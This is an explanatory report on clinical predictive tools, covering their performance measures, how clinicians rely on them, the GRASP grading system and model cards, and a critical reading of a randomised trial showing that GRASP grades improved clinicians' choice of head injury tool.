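# How structured information about predictive tools affects which tools clinicians choose and how they use them

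## Predictive tools and what it means to rely on them well

A clinical predictive tool is a rule, score or model that estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will have a later outcome, such as a return to hospital. Doctors and nurses use these tools to help decide who needs a scan, who can go home and who needs closer watching. The tools range in complexity from paper checklists to machine-learning models that run inside a hospital's electronic records.

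Clinicians have far more predictive tools to choose from than they have time to compare. In *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools*, Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019) found that 107 of the 426 tools and calculators on MDCalc, a medical reference website, were both clinical and predictive. They write that clinicians have traditionally chosen among such tools by subjective judgement and by which ones they happened to have come across. One remedy is a structured summary, which briefly describes a tool's purpose, evidence, performance and limits in a standard format. GRASP, the grading system that Khalifa and colleagues proposed, produces one kind of summary, and the model card, a standard document about an AI model, is another. Experiments and hospital records are needed to find out whether clinicians who get such a summary choose better tools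 or use their tools more wisely.

The PECARN head injury rule, named after the US research network that developed it, is a simple tool. Most children who hit their heads need no treatment, but a few have a serious injury inside the skull. A CT scan can quickly show which children do, but it exposes them to radiation that may add to their risk of cancer. *Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children* (Babl, Borland and colleagues, 2017) lists the seven things a doctor checks in a child of two or over: a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale (the usual scale of consciousness, where 15 is normal), other signs of an altered mental state, signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, loss of consciousness, vomiting, severe headache, and a severe mechanism of injury, such as a fall of more than 1.5 metres. If the child has none of them, the rule's advice is not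 to scan.

The Epic Sepsis Model is too complex to calculate by hand. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released version 2 in 2022 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model combines many decision trees, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication among its inputs. Every 15 minutes, the software gives each patient in the emergency department or on the wards a score from 0 to 100, and a high enough score triggers an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the model in August 2025.

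### Adopting, consulting and weighing

Clinicians and their employers make three separate decisions about a tool. One is whether to adopt it. A single doctor may make that decision, but often a hospital, a regional body or the committee behind a clinical guideline does.

Then, with a patient in the room, the clinician decides whether to consult the tool. If it is a checklist, the clinician has to remember that it exists and notice whether it applies. Babl and colleagues studied 20,137 children at ten emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand, and found that the PECARN rule applied to about three quarters of them and a Canadian rule called CATCH to only a quarter. Epic's score appears automatically, so the clinician decides only whether to attend to the alert.

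Finally, clinicians must decide how much weight to give the output. Psychologists study this with a "judge-advisor" set-up, in which one person receives advice and decides how to use it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures: how often people switch their answer to match the advice, and how far they move towards it. A doctor who first estimates a patient's risk at 10%, then sees the tool's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, has moved halfway.

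Hospitals and clinicians can get one of these decisions right and another wrong. For example, a hospital may buy an excellent tool that nobody opens, or a nurse may check a poor tool every day but rightly disregard its output. A summary that helps a committee choose a tool may not help a doctor decide how much weight to give one patient's score, so an experiment on adoption is weak evidence about bedside use.

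### What the performance figures mean

Suppose clinicians see 1,000 children with head injuries, and 20 of the children (2%) have the injury the tool is meant to detect. The tool has a sensitivity of 95%, so it gives a positive result in 95% of the children who have that injury. Its specificity is 80%, so it gives a negative result in 80% of those who do not.

| | Injury | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
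| Tool positive | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Tool negative | 1 | 784 | 785 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool misses one child and raises 196 false alarms. Only 19 of its 215 positive results are correct, giving a positive predictive value of about 9%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 784 out of 785. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity is calculated among patients who turn out to have the condition, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. The predictive values are calculated among patients with a given result, which the doctor does know. They also depend on how common the condition is. If 20% of the children had the injury, 190 of the same tool's 350 positive results would be correct, or 54%.

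Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here 803 out of 1,000, or 80%. A tool that declared every child uninjured would score 98% and miss all 20 injuries. The rarer the condition, the higher such a tool would score. Accuracy also treats a missed injury and a needless scan as equally bad, which hardly any doctor would. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend extensive surgery from a risk of 10% upwards, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that treats a cancer. The head injury tool in the table produces about ten false alarms per injury found. Whether that is acceptable is a medical judgement, and the accuracy figure doesn't help doctors make it.

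The example is realistic. Babl and colleagues tested CHALICE, a head injury rule from the UK, on about 20,000 children, 2% of whom had the injury it is meant to detect. Its sensitivity was 92.3% and its specificity was 78.1%, but only 7.9% of its positive results were correct. It missed the injury in 31 children, two of whom needed neurosurgery.

Many tools produce a score or a probability and leave the cut-off to the user. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance alone would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

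The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are very inaccurate. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then appear safe. This error would show up in the tool's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match the observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had a very good AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

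The source of these numbers matters as much as their size. Internal validation tests a tool on patients from the population it was built on, while external validation tests it on patients from another place, period or type of hospital. PECARN has performed well in both. The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* give its internal sensitivity as 100% in children under two and 96.8% in older children. In external validation, Babl and colleagues found 100% and 99.0%, and Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, found 100% and 98.8% at six US emergency departments. CHALICE's sensitivity fell from 99% in the original study to 92.3% in external validation. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did far worse. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model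 of Sepsis*, its AUC in external tests ranged from 0.83 down to 0.47, which is worse than chance.

Version 2 is better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after each had tuned the model to its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But when the cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the positive results were correct. That cut-off was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at the first but not the second.

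None of this shows that patients do better. Impact after adoption means the change in care or outcomes once clinicians use the tool, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure it. An accurate tool does not necessarily have an impact. The Centor score, which estimates the chance that a sore throat is a streptococcal infection, did well in every external validation that Khalifa and colleagues found. But of five studies of its effect on antibiotic prescribing, one found a 22% reduction and four found none. The Ottawa knee rule is a five-item checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray. In a controlled trial with 3,907 patients, it reduced the number of X-rays without missing any fractures. Impact also depends greatly on what doctors were doing before. The Australian and New Zealand doctors scanned about 8% of children with mild head injuries at the first visit, and Babl and colleagues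 estimated that following CHALICE would have raised that to 22%.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Reliance is what a clinician does with a tool's output. Researchers distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Similarly, participants in a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of whom were nurses, reported lower trust on average in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

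Over-reliance is following a tool's advice when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting advice that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, possibly with fatal results. Küper and colleagues (2025) may have observed a milder form in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but they mostly kept to their own opinion, which protects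 against bad advice but also means that some good advice goes unused.

Appropriate reliance means following a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might respond to a sepsis alert by treating a patient who has sepsis, then examine another patient with the same alert, find no infection and hold off on antibiotics. Always following the tool's advice is not appropriate reliance, even if the tool is usually right. Raees and Papangelis class that as mere compliance.

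Automation bias, one route to over-reliance, is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, which leads to errors of commission, or to miss what the system did not flag, which leads to errors of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both types of error. In the study, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for fictional patients on a simulated system, and every case included one harmful prescription. Without alerts, students missed it in 49% of cases. When an alert system failed to flag the harmful drug, they missed it in 78%, evidently because they took the lack of an alert to mean the drug was safe. When the same faulty system warned against a safe drug, students withheld that drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. They had access to a drug reference throughout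 and had been told to check it. Students also showed a little under-reliance when the alerts were correct, overriding them and prescribing the harmful drug in 8% of cases.

Researchers differ somewhat on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person starts with the right answer and then changes it to match the wrong advice. The narrower definition, which is used in some formulas for scoring reliance, distinguishes doctors whom the tool misled from doctors who would have been wrong without it. But it requires knowing the doctor's first answer, which is rarely recorded in ordinary care.

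It is also hard to say when a tool that gives probabilities is wrong. A doctor who scans all 215 children with a positive result will find no injury in 196 of them, and a crude count would treat each of those scans as following bad advice. Scanning them all may still be the right policy if missing an injury is harmful enough. Lyell and colleagues avoided this problem by planting only unambiguous errors. In clinical practice, the fairer test is whether doctors give the output as much weight as the tool's record justifies, which they can hardly do without knowing that record.

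### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which clinicians see a summary or which advice they get, so a difference between the groups larger than luck would produce is an effect of what they saw. Many of these experiments are also vignette studies, which use written cases in place of patients. The researcher knows the right answer and can make the tool wrong on purpose, which would be unacceptable with real patients. But vignettes are less realistic than practice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with physicians, acknowledges that clinicians normally have a patient's history and other illnesses to go on, and often more than two options. A survey can show what clinicians know, prefer and believe they do, but they may act differently in practice. Records of routine use show real behaviour, such as how often clinicians open a tool or override it,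 but seldom what they would have decided without it. The tool can also affect what is recorded. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may have prompted extra orders for antibiotics and cultures, which were part of their definition of a sepsis case. Evidence about patient outcomes is the scarcest. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together in healthcare, and found that researchers had usually measured short-term performance on the task rather than patient outcomes.

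## What structured summaries contain and how a grade is assigned

GRASP reduces the published evidence on a predictive tool to a letter and a number, such as A1 or C3. Trained graders collect and read the studies, assign the grade and write a detailed report to justify it. Clinicians and guideline committees use the grade and the report to compare tools before anyone puts one into practice. Khalifa and colleagues took part of the approach from GRADE, which guideline writers use to rate the evidence behind treatments.

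### How graders reach a grade

The letter in a grade shows the latest phase in which researchers have evaluated the tool. Phase C comes before implementation and covers predictive performance. Phase B, planning for implementation, covers usability and potential effect. A usability study tests whether clinicians can use the tool easily and without mistakes. A study of potential effect estimates what would happen if they adopted it, often with a cost-effectiveness model. Phase A comes after implementation and covers the tool's impact on patients' health or safety, or on the efficiency of care. The number shows the level of evidence within the phase, and 1 is the highest.

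| Grade | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| A1 | Controlled trials of impact, randomised or not |
| A2 | Observational studies of impact |
| A3 | Subjective studies of impact, such as an expert panel's report |
| B1 | Studies of both potential effect and usability |
| B2 | Studies of potential effect only |
| B3 | Studies of usability only |
| C1 | External validation more than once |
| C2 | External validation once |
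| C3 | Internal validation only |
| C0 | Internal validation missing, inadequate or poorly reported |

Graders also decide the direction of the evidence. It is positive if every study reached a positive conclusion, negative if every study reached a negative or equivocal one, and mixed otherwise. Mixed evidence is common, so *Validating and Updating GRASP* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego, 2019) sets out a protocol for resolving it. Graders check whether each study matched the tool's specifications for prediction task, outcome, users, setting and kind of patient. They also judge each study's quality by its sample size, data collection, methods and the credibility of its authors or their institution.

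A single high-quality study that matches the specifications outweighs any number of weaker studies that reached the opposite conclusion. If the best studies disagree, graders follow the majority. If the best studies split evenly, graders turn to the weaker studies, and if there are none, they compare the reported figures.

A tool's final grade is the highest phase, and the highest level within that phase, at which the evidence is positive or the protocol resolves it as positive. A tool that does badly in phase A is therefore graded on its best result in phase B or C.

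### The rules applied to four tools

Khalifa and colleagues first tried the system on five tools drawn at random from the 107 clinical predictive tools on MDCalc. The Ottawa knee rule received the highest grade of the five, A1. A systematic review had found 11 external validation studies of the rule, and the six that could be pooled, with 4,249 adults, showed high sensitivity. Two controlled trials had also tested the rule's impact. The trial with 3,907 patients found fewer X-rays, shorter waits and lower costs. In the other, doctors referred a smaller share of patients for X-rays and the hospital saved money. Neither trial was randomised, but A1 doesn't require that. Both reached positive conclusions, so there was no conflict for the protocol to resolve.

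The LACE index received the lowest of the five grades. It predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using the length of the stay, how urgent the admission was, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits. In validation studies, it performed well in 26,045 patients from six Toronto hospitals and 59,652 patients from across Alberta, but poorly in 507 older patients in the UK and 253 US patients with heart failure. Khalifa and colleagues gave the UK and US studies less weight because these were small and covered narrower groups than the index was built for, so they rated the evidence on external validity as positive overall. They found no studies of usability, potential effect or impact, so they graded the index C1, the highest grade a tool can get on predictive performance alone.

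The Centor score for sore throats is an example of a tool that failed in phase A. Of five studies of its effect on prescribing, only one, a randomised trial, found a reduction. Three of the other four were also randomised trials. Under the protocol, this mixed evidence counted as negative, so the graders moved to phase B. There they found one study in which small groups of primary care clinicians had tried the score inside an electronic record and liked it. They graded the score B1, which under the original rules meant usability. Khalifa and colleagues later reordered phase B, and the same evidence is now graded B3.

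The Centor score has a higher grade than the LACE index because ten clinicians and then another eight found it easy to use, even though four studies had found that it made no difference to prescribing. Nobody had published an impact study of the LACE index. Readers can't tell from the grade alone whether a tool failed in practice or has never been tried there.

The Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses and doctors use to spot hospital patients who are getting worse, fared better under the protocol. One before-and-after study found no benefit to patient safety, but three later ones did, including an eight-year study in which cardiac arrests and deaths fell. The score received a grade of A2 although Khalifa and colleagues found nothing on its usability or potential effect, so a tool can evidently reach a higher phase without evidence from a lower one.

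### Grades for 14 children's head injury tools

*Grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools for paediatric head injury* (Khalifa and Gallego, 2019) found 14 tools that emergency doctors can use to decide whether to scan a child with a head injury, and graded them all under the revised rules.

| Grade | Tools | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | PECARN | Three observational studies of impact, two of them favourable |
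| B2 | CHALICE | Six studies of potential effect, four of them favourable |
| C1 | CATCH, NEXUS II | Several external validations |
| C2 | Palchak | One external validation |
| C3 | Haydel, Atabaki, Buchanich | Internal validation only |
| C0 | Da Dalt, Greenes, Klemetti | Internal validation not clearly reported |
| C0 | Quayle, Dietrich, Güzel | Symptoms and signs did not predict scan findings well enough |

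PECARN was the only one of the 14 tools with published studies of its impact. In two of the three studies, CT scans fell significantly when the rule was introduced, and there were no safety problems. According to the third, the rule's intermediate-risk signs had not played a major part in doctors' decisions to scan.

CHALICE's grade doesn't show how sharply the studies behind it disagree. Two studies from 2010 predicted that the rule would increase the number of scans, and four later ones predicted that it would safely reduce them. Under the protocol, the grade reflects the four later studies. But Babl and colleagues expected the rule to nearly triple scanning in Australia and New Zealand, so what most studies from different places predicted is a poor guide for any particular hospital.

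The grades did not correspond to accuracy. Da Dalt's rule had the best figures of the 14, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87%, but it got the lowest grade, C0. PECARN's specificity was only 59%. This is more reasonable than it looks, because the figures come from the studies in which researchers developed the rules, and a rule can easily look perfect on the patients it was built on. Buchanich's rule also had a sensitivity of 100%, in a study of 97 children. Without a clear report of internal validation, readers cannot tell whether Da Dalt's rule would be as accurate in other patients. C0 does not distinguish rules like this one, which might be excellent, from rules that failed.

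The grades did correlate with the number of patients in the development study (42,412 for PECARN), the number of citations and, most strongly, the number of studies about the tool. Khalifa and Gallego conclude that good development studies, credible authors and well-funded research networks matter more to a tool's success than high accuracy alone. That may be right, but part of the correlation comes from the grading rules. A tool needs several validation studies to reach C1, and it can reach phase A only if somebody adopts it and publishes the results, so a new tool will have a low grade however good it is.

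### Expert opinion and agreement between graders

To check their criteria, Khalifa and colleagues invited 882 researchers who had published on predictive tools or decision support, and 81 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average agreement with the criteria was 4.35. The experts agreed most strongly that graders should consider predictive performance (4.87) and impact (4.78). They agreed slightly less with ranking impact studies as experimental, observational and subjective (4.16). They did not support the original order of phase B, which ranked usability above potential effect (2.97). Most of those who commented wanted the reverse, because a tool that is easy to use but doesn't affect care is useless. Khalifa and colleagues changed the order and added a top level for tools with both kinds of evidence.

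The response rate was 9%, and the experts were people who publish on such tools rather than ordinary users. Their answers support the choice of criteria but are not evidence that the grades help anyone choose well.

The test of agreement was even smaller. Khalifa and colleagues trained two experienced researchers for four hours each and had them grade eight tools independently. The rank correlation between their grades was 0.988, where 1 would mean they ranked the tools in exactly the same order. They gave six of the eight tools the same grade, but differed over the Centor score (B2 or B3) and the Ottawa knee rule (A1 or A2). In both cases, a grader has to decide what kind of study counts. The correlation is so high partly because the tools' grades ranged from C0 to A1, so a disagreement of one level has little effect on it.

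The researchers also received the full text of every published study on each tool. In real use, graders would have to find those studies themselves, and two graders searching separately could easily find different ones. The test therefore shows that trained people can apply the rules fairly consistently to the same evidence, but it was too small to show how often they would disagree on a hard case.

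### What a single grade leaves out

Because the highest phase takes priority, A3 outranks C1. A tool with only internal validation would get an A3 if a hospital adopted it and an expert panel then reported that it had improved care. CATCH stays at C1, even though it proved valid in all nine of the external validation studies that Khalifa and Gallego counted. Putting impact first makes sense, since the Centor score was accurate but changed little. However, an expert panel's opinion is weak evidence of impact, and most doctors would probably prefer the nine validations.

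In the paper that introduced GRASP, Khalifa and colleagues describe the grade as a code, not an ordinal quantity. They note that a clinician might reasonably prefer an A2 tool that made patients safer in two observational studies to an A1 tool that cut costs in one experiment. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because anyone who sees an A next to a C will take it as a ranking. They themselves treated the grades as ordinal when they tested agreement, and in their later trial, *Evaluating the Impact of the Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools Framework* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego Luxan, 2020), they counted PECARN as the one correct choice among five children's tools.

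The grade also contains no effect size. Graders combine the studies' conclusions rather than their numerical results, because the studies measure too many different things to pool. Wells' criteria, a score for how likely a patient is to have a blood clot in the lung, got an A2 because a single before-and-after study found that doctors ordered fewer inappropriate scans. The grade would have been the same whether the improvement was slight or enormous, as long as the study's conclusion was positive. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that relying on authors' conclusions introduces some subjectivity, and that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

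The grade also does not show whether a tool suits a particular hospital's patients. The LACE index, graded C1, did poorly in older British patients, and the Modified Early Warning Score, graded A2, was poor at predicting deaths among patients with sepsis. The protocol makes this problem worse by giving less weight to studies whose patients differ from those the tool was designed for. That is sensible for a single grade meant for general use, but a doctor on a geriatric ward needs the studies of older patients that the protocol gives less weight.

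Much of the missing information is in the detailed report that comes with each grade. It lists the intended users and patients, the recommended action, the inputs and any endorsements. The revised version also has a table of the individual studies and a label for the kind of benefit, such as "Grade A2 - Efficiency". It also includes some details of doubtful use to a clinician, such as the impact factor of the journal that published the tool. The report is worth reading, but a doctor with little time may well read only the grade. Both the grade and the report go out of date whenever researchers publish a new study, and Khalifa and colleagues think that keeping them current would require at least partly automated searching.

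### Summaries that describe one tool

Other summaries don't grade anything. They describe one tool, usually an AI model, in a standard layout.

The Model Facts label was created after a hospital model was nearly misused. A team had built the model to predict, at admission, which patients would die during their stay, so that doctors could discuss the goals of care and involve palliative specialists early. Then somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains the danger using an older model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. In that model's data, patients with asthma were less likely to die, because doctors had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have selected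 the patients with asthma.

The label is a single page for the clinicians who use a model's output. It has the model's name, version and location, a summary, an explanation of how the model calculates the score, the model's validation and performance, directions for use, warnings, and links to further details. Sendak and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts sepsis. According to the warnings on that label, clinicians should not use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in settings where nobody has evaluated it, such as intensive care, or to assign treatment automatically.

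Sendak and colleagues write that the AUC, a commonly reported performance figure, "provides no actionable guidance" to a clinician who has just received an alert. They also want every hospital that adopts a model to issue its own label with local performance figures, much as hospitals keep local data on which antibiotics still work. GRASP has no equivalent of these local labels. Sendak and colleagues only proposed their label and say that its design still needs rigorous testing, whereas the "Drug Facts" boxes that helped to inspire it had been through several randomised trials.

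The applied model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is longer than Model Facts, and its draft (CHAI, 2024) is meant mainly for buying and governing AI systems. The working group on the card included staff from hospitals, universities and software companies. The developer of the AI system fills in the card. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) begins with uses and warnings, much like Model Facts, followed by a section called "Trust Ingredients" on the model's inputs, training data, funding and maintenance. The last part covers three groups of key metrics: usefulness, usability and efficacy; fairness and equity; and safety and reliability. For each group, the developer gives the aim, the result, an interpretation, the type of test and the data behind it.

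CHAI's draft includes a completed card for an Aidoc product that flags head scans that may show bleeding so that radiologists read them sooner. The card is an illustration still under review, and it shows how much depends on whoever fills it in. The instructions define four types of test (internal, external, local and prospective), but the card's entry under "Test Type" is "Retrospective, blinded, multicenter study", which could be internal or external. The entry for known biases is "None", although the card later says that the race of the patients in the test was unavailable.

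The card gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 95%, based on 220 scans. It mentions the positive predictive value but gives no figure, so a radiologist would have to calculate it. If one scan in 20 showed a bleed, about half of the flagged scans would be false alarms.

CHAI designed its card to help developers meet a US rule on certified health software. For predictive tools that a software developer supplied as part of its certified product, the rule required 31 items of information, called source attributes. ONC (2024), a guide from the government office that ran the certification programme, sorts them into nine groups:

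- the developer, the funding and the kind of output
- the purpose, with the intended patients, users and role in decisions
- uses to avoid, and known risks
- the training data and the inputs, including whether they include race, sex or age
- steps taken to make the tool fair
- how external validation was done, by whom and on which patients
- measures of validity and fairness, and any studies of patient outcomes
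- monitoring over time, with results on local data
- the schedule for updates and corrections

A developer could leave 11 of the 31 blank, as long as the software showed the information as unavailable. The 11 included everything about external validation, the references to studies of outcomes, and the results on local data. The only performance figures a developer always had to supply were those from internal validation, which are enough for a C3 under GRASP. All the evidence that could earn a higher grade was either optional or, like usability testing, not on the list.

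Many tools have no such evidence, and a field marked "unavailable" is still informative. Developers also had to fill in a blank once they learned of a relevant result. But ONC's rule did not prescribe measures, minimum standards or a layout. It also let each hospital decide which staff could see the attributes, so access could go to administrators rather than the doctors and nurses who used the tool.

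### Describing one tool and ranking several

A card describes one tool and doesn't show whether a better one exists. A clinician can compare two tools from their cards only if both developers report the same measures on similar patients. Neither ONC nor CHAI requires this, so one developer can report an AUC and another a sensitivity at a cut-off it chose. GRASP grades every tool on the same scale, but the grade leaves out nearly all the detail.

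The information also comes from different sources. GRASP graders use published studies and can be people with no stake in the result, but they have nothing to grade when a company hasn't published. Developers want to sell their product, but they know about their own unpublished tests and can describe the product on the day of its release.

Because of these differences, grades and cards suit different decisions. A table of grades would help an emergency department choose among 14 head injury rules much more than 14 cards would. Once the department has adopted PECARN, PECARN's A2 grade is of little help to a doctor treating an injured child. The doctor needs to know that PECARN is only for minor head injuries, which a grade doesn't show and which belongs among the warnings on a card.

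## A randomised trial of choosing among head injury tools

In a randomised trial run in 2019 and published in 2020, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether GRASP grades help clinicians choose better among rival tools. Each participant chose a head injury tool twice, once with GRASP and once without. They picked a tool that the researchers counted as correct 88.1% of the time with GRASP and 53.7% without it.

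The difference is large and almost certainly not due to chance. But the correct tool always had the top grade in the table, so the trial mainly shows that clinicians can read a table of grades and are willing to act on it. It is much weaker evidence that they would choose tools that are better by any standard other than GRASP's.

### Two choices, one with grades and one without

Khalifa and colleagues collected email addresses from recent papers on emergency medicine and decision support, and invited 3,282 authors to take a web survey. Over six weeks, 242 people opened the first page, 218 agreed to take part and 198 finished. The analysis covers 194 valid responses, 5.9% of the number invited.

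Participants had to imagine that they ran a busy emergency department and were choosing one of five tools, either to use there or to recommend in a guideline. The tools help doctors decide which patients with a head injury need a CT scan. There were two sets of five tools, one for children and one for adults.

When choosing with GRASP, participants got a summary table with one line per tool and the full report on each. When choosing without it, they got a few lines on who developed each tool, where, when and for what purpose, with a link to the study that first described it. They could search the internet both times.

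Chance decided which set came first and which of the two came with GRASP, so there were four sequences:

- children's tools without GRASP, then adult tools with it
- children's tools with GRASP, then adult tools without it
- adult tools without GRASP, then children's tools with it
- adult tools with GRASP, then children's tools without it

Nobody judged the same tools twice, so nobody could copy an answer from the first choice to the second.

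The researchers compared each participant's choice with GRASP to the same participant's choice without it, although the abstract describes a control group that reviewed the original papers and an intervention group that reviewed the GRASP summary, as though these were different people. Comparing participants with themselves is a good design, because a participant's general ability affects both choices and largely cancels out. Its weakness is that people can learn from the first task. Someone who started with GRASP might look for validation studies in the second task, which would raise the scores without GRASP and make its effect look smaller. Everyone had also read a short explanation of the grading system on the survey's first page.

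The summary tables appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Using GRASP Framework* (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego, 2019). Each line listed the tool's grade, country, year, citation count and number of studies about it, with symbols for the direction of the evidence at each level.

| Tool | Patients | Grade | Citations | Studies | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
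| PECARN | Children | A2 | 886 | 24 | Yes |
| CHALICE | Children | B2 | 308 | 15 | No |
| CATCH | Children | C1 | 321 | 12 | No |
| Palchak | Children | C2 | 247 | 3 | No |
| Atabaki | Children | C3 | 111 | 1 | No |
| Canadian CT Head Rule | Adults | C1 | 1,098 | 23 | Yes |
| New Orleans Criteria | Adults | C1 | 907 | 11 | Yes |
| Miller criteria | Adults | C3 | 210 | 2 | No |
| Kimberley Hospital Rule | Adults | C3 | 7 | 1 | No |
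| Ibañez model | Adults | C0 | 165 | 1 | No |

### Results on seven outcomes

After each choice, participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers also recorded whether the choice was correct and how long it took. Because they were testing seven outcomes, they treated a result as significant only if its P value was below .007, instead of the usual .05.

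| Outcome | Without GRASP | With GRASP | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 53.7% | 88.1% | <.001 |
| Based the choice on guessing (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 1.98 | <.001 |
| Based it on prior knowledge or experience (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.27 | .003 |
| Based it on the information provided (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 4.10 | <.001 |
| Confident in the choice (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.96 | <.001 |
| Satisfied with the choice (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.99 | <.001 |
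| Mean time taken | 14.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes | .39 |

The abstract reports the first result as a 64% increase in correct decisions, which is the relative change. The absolute increase was about 34 percentage points, with a 99.3% confidence interval from 23 to 45.

Khalifa and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of the difference between a participant's two scores. Each choice was either right or wrong, so these figures fit only one result, in which 74 participants were wrong without GRASP and right with it, and eight were right without it and wrong with it. The other 112 scored the same both times. Some of the 82 changes would have happened anyway, because the adult set had two correct answers and the children's set had only one. But participants were randomly assigned to use GRASP with either the easier or the harder set, so this can't explain why 74 improved and only eight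 got worse.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the choices. Participants could tell from the survey's title that it was meant to validate a new framework and, having volunteered to help, might well have rated their experience with it generously. They also relied more on the information provided when they had more of it, which is hardly surprising. Confidence rose by 0.41 of a point, or about a tenth of the scale.

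The rating for prior knowledge fell only a little. Even with the grades on the screen, it averaged 3.27, slightly above the neutral midpoint. Clinicians evidently used the grades alongside what they already knew.

Participants gave GRASP an average of 72.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as very good. Of the 122 who commented on whether it was useful, 108 said it was. The 14 critics gave conflicting reasons. One found the summary "too complicated", while another called it "oversimplified and missing some important parameters". A third participant suggested it might help more when the decision was less clear, and asked for more about each tool's strengths and weaknesses. This is a good point, because one or two tools in each set had far more evidence behind them than the rest, which made the choice easier than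 one between tools with similar records.

### The effect on time

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that GRASP made choosing more efficient, but their data don't establish this. The mean time fell from 14.5 minutes to 7.0, with a P value of .39. If GRASP had no effect on time, a difference at least that large would occur in about 39% of such trials. The confidence interval ran from 31 minutes saved to 16 minutes lost.

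Part of the problem is how the survey software measured time. It counted all the time between a page loading and the participant pressing "Next", whether or not the participant was reading. Participants could also leave the survey and come back the next day, and a few people doing so would be enough to dominate the average. The standard deviation of the difference was about two hours.

Percentiles are less sensitive to such extremes, and all of them were lower with GRASP. Half of the participants finished within 2.2 minutes without it and 1.8 minutes with it, a difference of about 25 seconds. The 90th percentile fell from 12.4 minutes to 6.4. So GRASP may well save time, especially for people who would otherwise search for a long while. But the P value printed beside the 90th percentile in the results table comes from comparing the means. The abstract also gives the 52% fall in the mean as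 the fall in the 90th percentile, which was 48%.

These figures also leave out the time needed to produce the grades. Someone has to find and read every study of every tool, and Khalifa and colleagues call this manual work a large burden. It could still be worthwhile if thousands of clinicians each saved 25 seconds by using the same table.

### How much of the score was guesswork

A participant who picked a tool at random would often have been right. The chance was one in five for the children's tools and two in five for the adult tools. Each participant made one choice with GRASP and one without, and the design gave each set of tools an equal chance of coming with GRASP. Random choice would therefore score about 30% in both conditions:

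(1/5 + 2/5) ÷ 2 = 3/10

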